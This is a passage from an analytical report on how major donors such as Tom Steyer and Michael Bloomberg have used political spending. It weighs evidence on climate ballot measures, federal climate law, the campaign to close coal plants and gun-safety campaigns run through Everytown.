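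This choice of message undermined Steyer's aim of showing politicians that voters would punish them over climate change. If NextGen had won Colorado with advertisements about abortion, other Republicans would have drawn a lesson about abortion. Using whichever message wins makes sense for a single-issue donor who wants to replace a hostile legislator, as Gill did, but much less sense for one who wants to prove that the issue itself wins votes.

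### The longer effort

Steyer said he would not have done anything differently, according to the New Republic's *Tom Steyer* (2014). He described 2014 as the first half of a strategy that ran to 2016, and said NextGen had signed up hundreds of thousands of voters who cared about the climate. He pointed out that several Republicans had stopped denying climate change and started saying "I'm not a scientist". Gardner ran advertisements about his support for wind power, and Scott agreed to meet climate scientists.

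These changes were real but small. Candidates had learned to avoid an awkward question, but that did not mean they supported a carbon cap. The environmental plan Scott released under pressure did not mention climate change. The new Republican Senate was expected to make James Inhofe, who had called global warming a hoax, chair of its environment committee.

The claim about building a lasting organisation is better supported. NextGen survived, and it later concentrated on registering young people and getting them to vote. Turnout among Americans aged 18 to 29 rose from 20% in the 2014 midterms to 36% in 2018, according to the Census Bureau. But turnout rose in every age group in 2018, the first national election after Donald Trump became president, so the increase is weak evidence of NextGen's effect. The programme had also drifted from its original purpose, since the young voters it registered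 might care more about Trump than about the climate. By then Steyer was also running a separate campaign for Trump's impeachment.

Steyer then spent far more on his own campaigns than he had on NextGen's candidates. His run for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination cost $342 million and won no delegates. In November 2025 he entered the race for governor of California, where he polled at 1%. By late May 2026, he had spent more on advertising than the $178.5 million Meg Whitman spent on her entire losing campaign in 2010 (Fortune, 2026). Whitman's total had been the state record, without adjusting for inflation.

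The top two candidates in California's primary advance to the general election, regardless of party. Steyer reached 19% in the last major poll and finished third, behind the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton. Miami Herald's *Ad nauseam* (2026) puts his own spending at $216 million. A week after the primary he had 1.9 million votes, about 200,000 fewer than Hilton, so he spent more than $110 per vote.

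The money helped, since few candidates rise from 1% to about a fifth of the vote without it, but its effect seems to have reached a limit. A veteran media buyer told the newspaper that voters who see too many advertisements start to feel the candidate is trying to buy them. In *Why Democrats rejected ‘class traitor’ Steyer in California*, Weigel (2026) gives more weight to two other problems. Democrats had become hostile to billionaires, and many feared that a crowded field would let two Republicans advance, so they moved to Becerra once he looked like the strongest Democrat.

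By this point Steyer was campaigning on health care, taxes and corporate power as well as the climate. Some environmentalists had still hoped that a contest between him and Becerra would keep climate policy in the news until November. Nieves (2026) reported in *Steyer’s exit from California governor’s race could spell bad news* that they were preparing for the subject to get less attention. Becerra then beat Hilton easily, according to LAist's *Democrat Xavier Becerra coasts to victory over Republican Steve Hilton* (2026).

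The two campaigns cost Steyer $558 million, more than seven times his disclosed political giving in 2014, and he won neither. Weigel thinks Steyer's lasting achievements came mostly from the ballot measures he funded before he focused on national politics.

### The Inflation Reduction Act

Congress finally passed a major climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It paid companies and households to use cleaner energy, mainly through 20 new or expanded tax credits (by the Congressional Research Service's count), and had no carbon cap. *What Was Philanthropy’s Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill* (Kavate, 2022) puts its energy and climate spending at $369 billion over ten years. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so the eventual cost could have been much higher. Canary Media, a clean-energy news site, gives a figure of up to $1.2 trillion.

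The law passed the Senate by one vote, with no Republican support, through reconciliation, which senators had ruled out for cap-and-trade. It would have failed under a 60-vote rule. This supports Romm's view that the filibuster mattered a great deal in 2010, although subsidies are also easier to vote for than a measure that raises energy prices.

Democrats had exactly 50 senators, so they needed the vote of Joe Manchin of West Virginia, who was close to the fossil-fuel industry. Manchin also brought some business support. Scher reports that Manchin's office published 33 pages of supportive statements, many of them from companies, and that the head of ExxonMobil praised the deal. The oil lobby and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed it but did not mount the kind of advertising campaign that had hurt the 2009 bill. They had little time to organize one, because President Biden signed the bill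 less than a month after Manchin agreed to the deal.

Donors have claimed a good deal of credit for the Inflation Reduction Act. ClimateWorks' *Philanthropy helped shape the Inflation Reduction Act* describes philanthropy's role as "pivotal", but ClimateWorks itself raises and distributes philanthropic money. Years of grants for policy research plausibly gave Congress a set of workable proposals, but it is much harder to show that Congress would have lacked them without the grants.

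Bill Gates has a more specific claim to influence. Accounting Today described in detail how he began courting Manchin over a meal in 2019 and kept in touch with him and other senators. When a bill depends on one man's vote, a donor he trusts may matter more than a national advertising campaign. But Manchin had strong reasons of his own to agree to a deal he had largely written, and the story of Gates's influence relies heavily on the people who took part in those private talks.

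Steyer can make a smaller claim to credit for the law. Jeanne Shaheen and Gary Peters, the two Senate candidates who won with NextGen's support in 2014, were still in office and voted for it. The law passed with no votes to spare, so it needed both of them. But Peters had won in 2014 by 13 points, and both had won another election since, so it is hard to credit their votes to NextGen's 2014 spending.

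### What survived 2025

Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress from January 2025. On 4 July, Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut back much of the 2022 law. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reports an estimate that the new law's energy provisions would raise about $499 billion over ten years. That is more than the 2022 law's original climate budget, because the expected cost of the 2022 tax credits had grown so much.

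Wind and solar power lost the most, with their tax credits closing to new projects by July 2026. Nuclear and geothermal power kept many of their incentives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025).

Sources disagree about how much grant and loan funding survived the 2025 law. Bermel (2026), in *Glass Half Full*, writes that the law rescinded the vast majority of these programmes, but Legal Planet's *What We Know About Trump’s Impact on Clean Energy* (2026) cites newer evidence that direct funding survived almost intact. Both could be right if agencies had already committed most of the money, because Congress cancelled the uncommitted funds. Projects under way would then keep their grants, but little would be left for new projects.

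The law was vulnerable because Democrats had passed it alone, and Republicans cut it back once they could pass a bill without Democratic votes. *This Moment in Climate Action*, a strategy paper for climate donors, criticises funders for investing almost entirely in coalitions suited to favourable conditions, and argues that this provoked a backlash. The claim about the backlash is harder to support than the criticism of funders' investments, because Republicans had opposed climate legislation for years before these coalitions won anything on this scale.

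A year after the rollback, the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) judged that the 2025 law had done less damage than it could have. But it found that the loss of the wind and solar credits and the administration's plans to increase fossil-fuel production had pushed the country further from its earlier emissions targets.

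## Climate: state ballot measures and the campaign to close coal plants

Climate donors got little from Congress in 2010 or from the candidates Tom Steyer backed in 2014, but they did better with state ballot measures and the campaign to close coal plants. Steyer was a leading funder of four ballot campaigns between 2010 and 2018, and his side won three. Michael Bloomberg paid for lawyers and organisers who argued for closures plant by plant, mostly in hearings few voters knew about.

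### Six ballot measures

| Measure | Main donors on the climate side | Money on the climate side | Money against | Vote for the climate side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 23 (2010), to suspend the state's climate law | Steyer, technology investors | $31 million | $10.5 million, mostly from oil companies | 62%, won |
| California Proposition 39 (2012), to raise a business tax and spend half the proceeds on clean energy | Steyer | About $30 million | Almost none | 61%, won |
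| Washington I-1631 (2018), to charge a fee on carbon emissions | The Nature Conservancy, Bill Gates, Bloomberg | About $16 million | About $31 million, mostly from oil companies | 43%, lost |
| Arizona Proposition 127 (2018), to require 50% renewable power by 2030 | Steyer's group NextGen | About $24 million | Over $30 million, from the main utility's side | About 30%, lost |
| Nevada Question 6 (2018), to require 50% renewable power by 2030 | NextGen | About $10 million | Little organised opposition | About 60%, won |
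| Washington I-2117 (2024), to repeal the state's climate law | Conservation groups, technology donors | About $16 million | Less, mostly from the hedge-fund manager Brian Heywood, who also funded other measures | 62%, won |

The climate side had more money in all four wins and less in both losses. But how much opponents spend depends partly on the measure's chances. Oil companies and utilities fund an opposition campaign when a measure would cost them a lot and they think they can defeat it. Proposition 39 ended a tax option that mainly benefited companies based outside California, and hardly anyone paid to fight it.

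### Defending California's law

California passed a law in 2006 that required the state to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2020. Proposition 23 would have suspended the law until unemployment stayed at 5.5% or lower for a year. Biber (2013) points out in *Cultivating a Green Political Landscape* that unemployment was then about 12% and had reached 5.5% only three times since 1976, so the suspension would effectively have been a repeal. The measure's backers chose wording that avoided attacking the law directly, according to *Defeating California's Dirty Energy Proposition* (2016), a review by E2, which campaigned against the measure.

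Two Texas refining companies, Valero and Tesoro, paid for most of the campaign to pass Proposition 23. Steyer gave $5 million to defeat it, the largest sum on a donor list that UCLA School of Law published before the vote. He led the opposition campaign with George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's former secretary of state. Shultz told fellow Republicans that dependence on oil was a national security problem, and the Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, also campaigned against the measure. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 23 battle marks new era in environmental politics* (2010) describes the opposition's 3,200 volunteers, 2.8 million phone calls and television advertisements, which presented the vote as Texas against California, although both refiners also had plants in California.

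The measure lost by 23 points on the day Republicans won the US House. It lost even in San Diego, Riverside and several other counties with more registered Republicans than Democrats. Shultz may have helped there, but Biber's county data cannot isolate his influence. Party was still by far the best predictor of how a county voted.

The polls suggest that the $31 million opposition campaign did not have to change many minds. Support for Proposition 23 was 36% in an early summer poll, 40% in September, 37% in October and 38% in the final count. Opposition rose from 38% in September to 62% on election day, mostly because undecided voters chose "no", as unsure voters often do on ballot measures. The campaign may have made the victory larger and safer, and it may have discouraged the oil companies from spending more.

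### Why defence may be easier

One advantage of defending a law is that undecided voters tend to favor the status quo, so a campaign against repeal only has to leave them doubtful, not persuade them to accept a change as a campaign for a new law must. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser found that "yes" and "no" spending was about equally effective in California, so the defender's advantage probably comes from this default rather than from each dollar having more effect.

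Biber offers a second explanation. Since the 1970s, California's energy policies had created companies that sold efficiency and renewable power, and had pushed utilities to invest in them. By 2010, these businesses stood to lose if Proposition 23 passed. According to Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 2)* (2013), the state's leading electric utilities gave money to defeat the measure, and Chevron, its largest oil company, stayed neutral. In Congress that same year, climate campaigners had given utilities free permits in return for their support, whereas California's earlier laws had already given its utilities much of their reason to support the climate law.

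Although Chevron stayed neutral on that measure, it was a major funder of Proposition 26, which made it harder for the state to impose fees on polluters. Proposition 26 received much less attention, and Californians passed it the same day.

Washington State comes closest to a direct comparison between campaigning for a new climate law and defending an existing one. Its voters rejected a carbon fee in 2018. The legislature passed a cap on emissions in 2021, and voters chose to keep it in 2024, when the climate side's share of the vote was 19 points higher than in 2018. By then the state was spending revenue from the law on local projects, which gave the beneficiaries a reason to defend it. But the oil industry spent heavily in 2018 and largely stayed out of the 2024 campaign, so we can't tell from these two votes how much of the 19-point difference came from defending an existing law.

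Campaigns defending the legal status quo sometimes lose. Supporters of same-sex marriage did in California in 2008 and in Maine in 2009, despite having the larger budget both times. Those marriage rights were only months old, and in Maine the law had not yet taken effect. Biber's argument implies that a law becomes safer from repeal as more people and companies come to depend on it, which would take longer than a few months.

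### Arizona and Nevada

On 6 November 2018, voters in Nevada and Arizona, two sunny neighbouring states, decided whether utilities should get half their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. NextGen had sponsored both measures, which pv magazine (2018) called twins, and both would have amended the state constitution. Nevada's Question 6 won about 60% of the vote, and Arizona's Proposition 127 won about 30%.

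Such measures did poorly in 2018. Besides Washington's carbon fee, voters rejected limits on oil and gas drilling in Colorado and a measure to protect fish habitats in Alaska. JURIST's *Clean energy measures suffer significant ballot losses* (2018) describes the Alaska measure as aimed at drilling. Given these losses, Nevada's result most needs explaining.

The clearest difference was the utilities' opposition. Groups allied with Arizona Public Service, the state's main electricity company, spent more than $30 million against the measure, according to Grist. They warned of higher bills and attacked the measure as the work of a Californian billionaire. A second Arizona utility said it would cost the average household $500 a year, according to Electrical Contractor, and opponents said the Palo Verde nuclear plant might close. NextGen's side responded with a study that predicted $4 billion in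 savings over two decades, but such long-term savings are harder to picture than an extra $500 a year.

In Nevada, the main utility, NV Energy, concentrated on defeating Question 3, a measure on the same ballot that would have ended its monopoly. Grist says the company stayed neutral on Question 6, while Utility Dive says it opposed the measure. Both may be partly right if NV Energy disliked Question 6 but did not pay to fight it. E&E News' *Ariz. renewable measure fails as Nev. sees split decision* also found less organised opposition in Nevada than in Arizona.

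Money alone cannot explain much of the gap. In Arizona, opponents spent only about $1.25 for every dollar spent by Steyer's side. Kalla and Broockman found that contacting voters about a ballot measure moved the result by about three points on average, and even three times that effect would leave about two-thirds of the 30-point gap unexplained. The utility's message probably mattered more than its spending advantage. Voters have reason to think their electricity company knows what power costs, even if they don't trust it.

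Question 6 was also a smaller change than Proposition 127. Nevada already required 25% renewable power by 2025, so Question 6 doubled the target. Arizona required 15%, so Proposition 127 more than tripled it. Nevada's legislature had passed a 40% target the year before, but the governor vetoed it. Nevadans could also vote yes with less at stake, because the amendment needed a second vote in 2020 to take effect.

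The wording may have mattered a little. Vote Smart, which compiles ballot information, describes the Arizona measure as "Imposing a New Mandate" on utilities and lists Nevada's as the "Renewable Energy Promotion Initiative". The first is a description and the second a short title, so they are weak evidence of what each voter read. Excluding nuclear power from the definition of renewable energy probably did more damage in Arizona. Both measures did this, but it didn't hurt the Nevada campaign because the state has no nuclear power stations. In Arizona, the utility based its argument about Palo Verde on the exclusion.

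Outside money does not explain the 30-point gap between Arizona and Nevada, because Steyer's money came from outside both states. Arizona was somewhat more Republican, but both states elected Democratic senators on the same day, so party alone cannot explain the gap either.

NextGen could have foreseen some of this, because it knew before filing the measure that Arizona had a large nuclear plant and a powerful utility that would lose money. A version that counted nuclear power, or a target closer to the existing one, would have been harder to attack. The distraction in Nevada was mostly luck. Nevada's legislature adopted the 50% target as an ordinary law in 2019, and voters confirmed the amendment in 2020.

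### Closing coal plants one by one

The Sierra Club began its coal campaign by opposing new plants. In the early 2000s, a White House task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney had called for about 200 of them. Campaigners fought the permit applications and blocked all but 30, according to MinnPost (2015). Grunwald adds in *Can the war on coal still be won?* that demand for electricity stopped growing after the 2008 financial crisis, so many of those plants would have been hard to justify anyway.

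The Sierra Club's board voted in 2006 to make this work a national effort, MinnPost reports. In 2011 Bloomberg gave $50 million to launch it as a formal campaign, Beyond Coal, which also aimed to close existing plants. He had thought the club shrill and anti-capitalist, and he insisted on a businesslike approach. His foundation's support had passed $174 million by 2021. In 2019 he also announced Beyond Carbon, a $500 million programme to close the remaining coal plants by 2030, stop new gas plants and elect politicians who supported climate action. He pledged another $500 million in 2023. These later sums cover work on gas and elections as well as coal closures.

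The method depends on how states regulate electricity. In much of the country a utility has a local monopoly, and a state commission decides what it may charge. When an old coal plant needs expensive pollution controls, the utility asks the commission to let it recover the cost from customers. Beyond Coal's lawyers joined these cases and argued that customers would pay less if the utility bought gas, wind or solar power instead. If the commission agreed, the utility had little reason to keep the plant open.

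Grunwald watched one of these cases in Oklahoma in 2015. The utility OG&E wanted the largest rate increase in the state's history to upgrade a coal plant. Kristin Henry, a Sierra Club lawyer, got an executive to admit that coal power already cost more than Oklahoma wind, and that the company had assumed no new coal regulations for 30 years, although the federal government was finalising four that year. Henry asked nothing about climate change. Lawyers for Walmart, the state's hospitals and a group of industrial companies, one of them owned by Koch Industries, made the same argument about cost.

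The coalition was broad, and its members didn't have to agree about the climate. It also worked against the advantage that Culpepper found established companies usually have when the public isn't watching. Before 2011, environmental groups rarely appeared at utility commissions. Bloomberg's money paid for people who could read a utility's financial model and find its flaws.

The Oklahoma case also showed the method's weakness. The commission rejected the upgrade, then reversed itself under political pressure. Henry won at the state Supreme Court in 2018, but OG&E had gone ahead with the work, and the commission eventually made customers pay for it.

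### How much was cheap gas?

The campaign says that 390 of the 530 coal plants operating when it began have retired or are set to. This counts a small, old plant the same as a huge one, and larger plants have closed more slowly. *The Effects of Ownership Structure on Coal Plant Retirements in the U.S.* (Trachtman and Alder, 2024) reports that coal generating capacity fell 41%, from 328 gigawatts in 2010 to 192 in 2022. More importantly, the campaign's count includes every closure, whether or not the campaign contributed to it.

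Fracking made natural gas much cheaper during the same years. Hans Daniels, the head of a coal-market consultancy, said the campaign's effect had "paled compared to cold, hard economics" (Storrow, 2019, *How much credit can Beyond Coal claim for plant closures?*).

In *Kicking Ash*, Drake and York (2021) tried to separate the causes of coal closures. They followed American coal units (a plant usually has several) from 2008 to 2016, during which 348 closed or switched to gas. They estimated how much each factor lengthened or shortened a unit's working life, controlling for the others.

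| Influence | Estimated effect on a unit's life |
|---|---|
| Beyond Coal targeted the unit | 24 months shorter |
| A federal rule on pollution that crosses state lines applied to it | About 21 months shorter |
| Nearby renewable plants ran at high average output | About 15 months shorter |
| Lower gas prices | No effect found, though steadier gas prices did speed up closures |

Beyond Coal had the largest effect on each unit it reached, but the federal rule reached many more units and had the larger total effect. Drake and York also estimate that other coal plants replaced 40% of the electricity that the closed units had produced, so closing a unit cut total coal generation by less than that unit's output.

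These results suggest a much larger effect than the coal industry's account does, but a smaller one than the campaign claims. On this estimate, Beyond Coal brought closures forward by about two years, when coal units normally last 50 to 60. That is far less than causing 390 closures, but still a lot for a pressure campaign. A separate model, in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the United States*, predicts that a carbon tax of $51 a ton would also bring closures forward by about two years, though the tax would apply to every plant.

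The estimate of the campaign's effect is probably too high. Beyond Coal went after the least efficient plants, much as Tim Gill's donors picked legislators who already looked beatable. Its lawyers may have spotted weaknesses that do not appear in Drake and York's data, and some of those plants would have closed early without the campaign. The estimate could also miss some closures, because a utility that saw a neighbour lose a case might have closed a plant the campaign never targeted.

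*The Effects of Fuel Prices, Environmental Regulations, and Other Factors* (Coglianese, Gerarden and Stock, 2018) attributes 92% of the decline in coal production over the same period to cheaper gas and 6% to environmental rules. An earlier study reviewed in the paper attributed only 49% to gas, but it measured the decline against old forecasts rather than actual production in 2008.

The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Coglianese and his colleagues explain how many tons of coal the country mined, while Drake and York explain when particular units shut. Cheap gas can make a plant run half as often for years before it closes. A nationwide fall in gas prices also affects almost every plant at once, so its effect is hard to detect by comparing plants. Coglianese and his colleagues did not include Beyond Coal as a separate factor, so their 92% figure doesn't rule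 out that the campaign affected individual plants.

Cheap gas and the campaign probably worked together. A regulated utility can keep earning money on a coal plant that costs more than the alternatives, because its customers can't switch to another supplier. Leah Stokes, a political scientist who studies energy policy, told Storrow that in some states economics alone would not close plants, and that somebody had to fight the utility. But if gas had stayed expensive, Beyond Coal's lawyers would have had a much weaker case. The campaign deserves credit for speeding up a decline that cheap gas had made likely, especially in states where regulators were inclined to protect coal.

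The coal campaign was cheap even on cautious assumptions. If Bloomberg's $174 million brought forward the closure of 200 units (an illustrative figure) by two years each, he paid about $435,000 per unit for each year of earlier closure. If the true effect was only a quarter as large, he paid about $1.7 million. These figures exclude other donors' contributions.

### Coal closures in 2026

Coal plant closures have nearly stopped. *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector* (Taylor and Reolfi, 2026) reports that less than one gigawatt of coal capacity retired in 2025, the lowest figure since 2009. Taylor and Reolfi work for the Environmental Defense Fund, which is fighting the administration in court over coal, but the figure comes from federal data. Utilities now expect much higher demand, largely from AI data centres, and the plants that were easiest to close have already closed.

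The federal government is also ordering plants to stay open, under a law that lets the Department of Energy keep power stations available in wartime or an emergency. In 2025, it ordered six plants to delay retirement. Two of them generated no electricity in the first three months of 2026 (Howland, 2026, *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*). The department announced another order on 30 November and claimed that more than 17 gigawatts of coal power had avoided closure in 2025 (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida*). That is more than six ordinary plants could supply, so the figure probably includes many closures that owners postponed without an order.

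The first coal plant to receive one of these orders was J.H. Campbell in Michigan, which its owner had arranged to replace with cheaper and cleaner sources. The Sierra Club, other environmental groups and three states sued. On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled unanimously for them. It held in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) that the emergency power covers only a serious shortage that needs immediate federal action, and that planning for reliable supply is otherwise the states' job. Two months later, the department issued its seventh order for the same plant. The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping Campbell open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant online*).

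These orders have postponed closures but have not reversed coal's decline. Coal supplies about a seventh of American electricity, down from nearly half in 2010. In November 2026, federal forecasters expected coal use to keep falling and renewables to meet most of the growth in demand (Walton 2026, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*). Evans (2026) calculates in *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other US president* that more coal plants have retired under Donald Trump than under any other president.

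The plants that have already shut are the campaign's most durable result, because reopening an old coal plant is expensive. Promised closures are much less secure. In October 2025 an Indiana utility, CenterPoint, postponed the retirement of a unit it had agreed to close by 2027. The Sierra Club's total of 390 includes both completed and promised closures. Grunwald thinks the campaign is now unlikely to end American coal power by 2030.

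## Gun safety: Michael Bloomberg and Everytown

Most Americans wanted background checks on private gun sales in 2013, but the Senate voted down a bill to require them. Michael Bloomberg, who was also paying for the campaign to close coal plants, has spent much of the time since then trying to turn that support into law. He has usually outspent his opponents in the contests he chose, but his biggest successes have come in states where Democrats were already gaining.

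### Why the Senate bill failed

Federal law makes licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, check whether a buyer has a criminal record or some other legal bar to owning a gun. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, then wrote a bill to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and online. On 17 April 2013 it received 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed to overcome a filibuster.

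Only four Republicans voted for the background check bill, according to Roll Call's *Senate Torpedoes Background Check Deal* (2013), and four Democrats from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota opposed it. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the bill but voted against it so that he could bring it back later, so it had 55 supporters. Winning over all four Democrats would have made 59, so the bill still needed at least one more Republican senator, and it would then have gone to a Republican House.

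The bill was also less popular than the idea behind it. In Pew Research Center's *Broad Support for Renewed Background Checks Bill, Skepticism about Its Chances* (2013), 81% of respondents favoured checks on private and gun-show sales, but 73% wanted Congress to pass the Senate bill. Among Republicans, 81% supported the idea and 57% the bill. Among Republicans who agreed with the Tea Party, support was 63% for the idea and 28% for the bill, which gave Republican senators worried about a primary good reason to pay attention to this group. Many of the doubters suspected that the bill contained other restrictions or would lead to them.

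Opponents of gun control also seemed more likely to vote on the issue. Pew found that 41% of people who put gun rights first would reject a candidate over gun policy even if they agreed on most other things, compared with 31% of those who put gun control first. The two camps were almost the same size, so these voters made up about 20% and 16% of the public, a fairly small gap. The gap in donations was much wider. In the previous six months, 12% of the gun-rights camp had given money to a group working on gun policy, compared with 3% of the gun-control camp.

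A Washington Post/ABC News poll from the same month suggested the opposite. HuffPost reported that 35% of registered voters in that poll would rule out a candidate who opposed wider background checks, and only 14% would rule out one who supported them. But another poll in the same article found that 55% of opponents had heard a lot about the Senate vote, compared with 40% of supporters, and voters cannot punish a senator for a vote they never heard about. People can easily tell a pollster that an issue is decisive without acting on it, so the figures on donations and attention are probably the better guide to what senators feared.

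### Two contests in 2013

Bloomberg had already tried to show that politicians could lose a seat for opposing gun control. In February 2013, Democrats in a Chicago-area district held a special primary for the US House. One candidate, former congresswoman Debbie Halvorson, had an "A" rating from the National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group. Bloomberg's super PAC, Independence USA, spent more than $2.2 million in the race, according to HuffPost's *Robin Kelly Illinois Election Win Aided By Big Bloomberg Spending*. By mid-February it had spent $1.3 million, all of it against Halvorson, while the five candidates who had filed reports had spent a total of $561,465 (HuffPost).

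Robin Kelly, a strong supporter of gun control, won 51.8% of the vote to Halvorson's 24.4% in a nearly complete count (CBS News, *Pro-gun control candidate wins Ill. House primary*). Bloomberg's super PAC spent $72.23 for each vote Kelly received, according to a Chicago Tribune calculation quoted in *Today's number* (Miller, 2013). Barack Obama and his allies had spent $25.33 per vote to win Ohio the year before. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people vote in a winter special election and Chicago television is expensive.

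A 27-point win is far bigger than the average effect of a few points that Kalla and Broockman found in primaries. But the money may have mattered more by changing who ran than by persuading voters. Another leading candidate, Toi Hutchinson, withdrew nine days before the vote and endorsed Kelly. Some local observers thought Bloomberg's advertising had driven her out and united the vote against Halvorson.

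The district was so Democratic that whoever won the primary was almost certain to go to Congress. That was not true of Arkansas, where Bloomberg's group of mayors ran advertisements after the Senate vote against Mark Pryor, one of the four Democrats who had voted no. Pryor lost his seat in 2014, but to a Republican who was even more opposed to gun control. Threatening a legislator helps a single-issue donor only if the likely replacement is better on the issue.

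Gun safety advocates fared much worse in Colorado. In March 2013, the legislature passed laws requiring background checks on private gun sales and limiting the size of ammunition magazines. Opponents collected enough signatures to force recall elections against two Democratic state senators, John Morse and Angela Giron, and both lost in September.

The senators' defenders had far more money. Sunlight Foundation's *Did guns beat money in Colorado recalls?* (2013) puts reported contributions at $4 million or more for the senators and $606,000 for the recalls, with two-thirds of the recall money coming from the NRA. But the totals it lists for the committees defending the senators add up to about $3.5 million, and they count some money twice because committees passed it to one another, so the advantage was probably less than six to one. Groups on both sides also spent money they did not have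 to report. Bloomberg gave $350,000, and the NRA told voters that he was dictating Colorado's laws from New York.

Morse lost by 343 votes. Only 17,845 people voted in his race, 38% fewer than in 2010, according to Drew DeSilver of the Pew Research Center. DeSilver argues that strong feelings matter most when few people vote. A court ruling had prevented the usual postal voting. A few hundred more committed supporters would have kept Morse in office, but several million dollars of spending had not produced them. Giron lost by about 12 points in a Democratic district, which is harder to attribute to low turnout.

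The recalls frightened politicians more than they changed policy. Two other recall drives that year failed, according to Media Matters' *What The Colorado Recall Doesn't Prove*. A third senator, Evie Hudak, resigned in November rather than face a second recall attempt, which let her party keep the seat. Democrats won back both lost seats in 2014, and the gun laws stayed in force.

### Buying an organisation

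Bloomberg's group of mayors had money and access to officials but few volunteers. It merged with Moms Demand Action, which had many, to form Everytown for Gun Safety, which launched in 2014. Shannon Watts, a mother of five in Indiana, had started Moms Demand Action on Facebook the day after the Sandy Hook shooting. Ballotpedia's *Everytown for Gun Safety* reports that Bloomberg planned to spend $50 million on the new group and that its model was Mothers Against Drunk Driving, which had changed state laws through local chapters.

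Everytown's main body is a 501(c)(4), alongside a charity for research and education and a separate political fund. By 2018 Bloomberg supplied about a third of its budget, according to Hakim and Shorey's *Gun Control Groups Eclipse NRA in Election Spending*. Everytown therefore depended less on its founder than Tom Steyer's NextGen had in 2014. Everytown also gave the gun-safety movement the kind of local network that Skocpol thinks the campaign for a carbon cap lacked.

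At first Everytown spent little on federal races. Ballotpedia's list of its independent spending on the 2014 federal elections adds up to less than $400,000, some of it supporting two Republicans, Susan Collins and Michael Fitzpatrick. Everytown put most of its political effort into the states, where it could get background checks on the ballot.

### Background checks on the ballot

| Measure | Main requirement | "Yes" vote | Democratic share of the latest presidential vote in the state |
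|---|---|---|---|
| Washington I-594 (2014) | Checks on most private sales | 59% | 56% |
| Nevada Question 1 (2016) | Checks on most private sales | 50.4% | 48% |
| Maine Question 3 (2016) | Checks on most private sales | 48% | 48% |
| Washington I-1491 (2016) | Red-flag law | 69% | 53% |
| Oregon Measure 114 (2022) | Permit to buy a gun, limit on magazines | 51% | 56% |
| Maine Question 2 (2025) | Red-flag law | 63% | 52% |

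(A red-flag law lets a court temporarily take guns from someone it finds dangerous.)

Washington's first measure was the easiest win for background checks. Supporters spent about $10 million, much of it from local technology billionaires including Bill Gates, Paul Allen and Steve Ballmer, and the NRA did little to oppose it. The measure received 1.2 million "yes" votes, so supporters spent about $8 for each one.

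The Nevada and Maine campaigns cost more and had worse results. The most detailed spending comparison is *Bloomberg has little to show for millions spent on gun control*, by John Lott, a prominent opponent of gun control. Lott says supporters spent $20 million in Nevada, or $35.30 per "yes" vote, and outspent opponents three to one there and six to one in Maine. He says Bloomberg was responsible for more than 90% of the money. The Nevada measure passed by about 9,900 votes out of 1.1 million, while Maine's lost by almost four percentage points.

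Lott's figures for the ballot measures fit the official vote totals, but his comparison of donations to federal candidates is misleading. He compares $48 million from Bloomberg between 2013 and 2016 with $2.1 million from the NRA. The NRA mostly bought its own advertising instead of donating to candidates, and it spent more than $55 million on federal elections in 2016 alone, according to *Gun Control Groups Spent $2.4 Million More Than the NRA in Midterm* (Corbett, 2018).

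Lott also argues that if 80% to 90% of Americans really wanted these checks, the measures would have won by landslides. He is right that the polls were a poor forecast. In all three states, the share voting for background checks was within about three points of the latest Democratic presidential candidate's share. Once the NRA and Bloomberg were campaigning on opposite sides, many Republicans who had liked the idea in a poll seem to have voted with their party. Voters may also have objected to details. Opponents in Maine warned that a hunter could break the law by lending a rifle to a friend, and many sheriffs in both states opposed the measures.

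Red-flag laws did much better, running more than ten points ahead of the Democratic vote both times. This may be because they affect far fewer gun owners. Two measures are a small sample, but a donor choosing what to put on the ballot would have learned more from them than from the national polls on background checks.

Bloomberg's money probably decided the result in Nevada, where a half-point gain would have been enough. If the $20 million added three points, the average that Kalla and Broockman found for ballot measures, it gained about 33,000 votes at $600 each. This is a better measure of the cost of persuasion than $35.30 per "yes" vote, which counts everyone who would have voted "yes" anyway.

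The measure still had no effect for three years, because it required dealers to run checks on private sales through the FBI instead of the state's own system, and the FBI refused to do them. In December 2016 Nevada's Republican attorney general, Adam Laxalt, declared the law unenforceable. He ran for governor in 2018 and lost to a Democrat, Steve Sisolak, who signed a corrected version in February 2019. It took effect in January 2020. More careful drafting might have avoided the delay at almost no cost.

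Oregon's measure was similarly delayed. Everytown's adviser Charlie Kelly celebrated it the day after the vote in *A Good Night for Gun Safety* (2022), but a state judge blocked it before it took effect, and an appeals court did not reverse him until March 2025.

Maine later adopted part of the background-check proposal its voters had rejected in 2016. After a gunman killed 18 people in Lewiston in October 2023, the legislature extended background checks to gun shows and advertised sales the next spring, and voters approved a red-flag law in 2025. The shooting probably did more to change Maine's laws than the 2016 campaign, although the campaign had left behind activists who knew which laws to ask for.

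### Virginia

Everytown considers Virginia its model success. It spent about $2.5 million on the state's legislative elections in November 2019, several times as much as the NRA, which is based there. Democrats won both chambers, giving them full control of the state government for the first time in more than 20 years. In 2020 they passed most of Governor Ralph Northam's gun-control package, including background checks on all gun sales, a red-flag law and a limit of one handgun purchase a month. A ban on assault weapons failed when four Democratic senators voted against it in committee.

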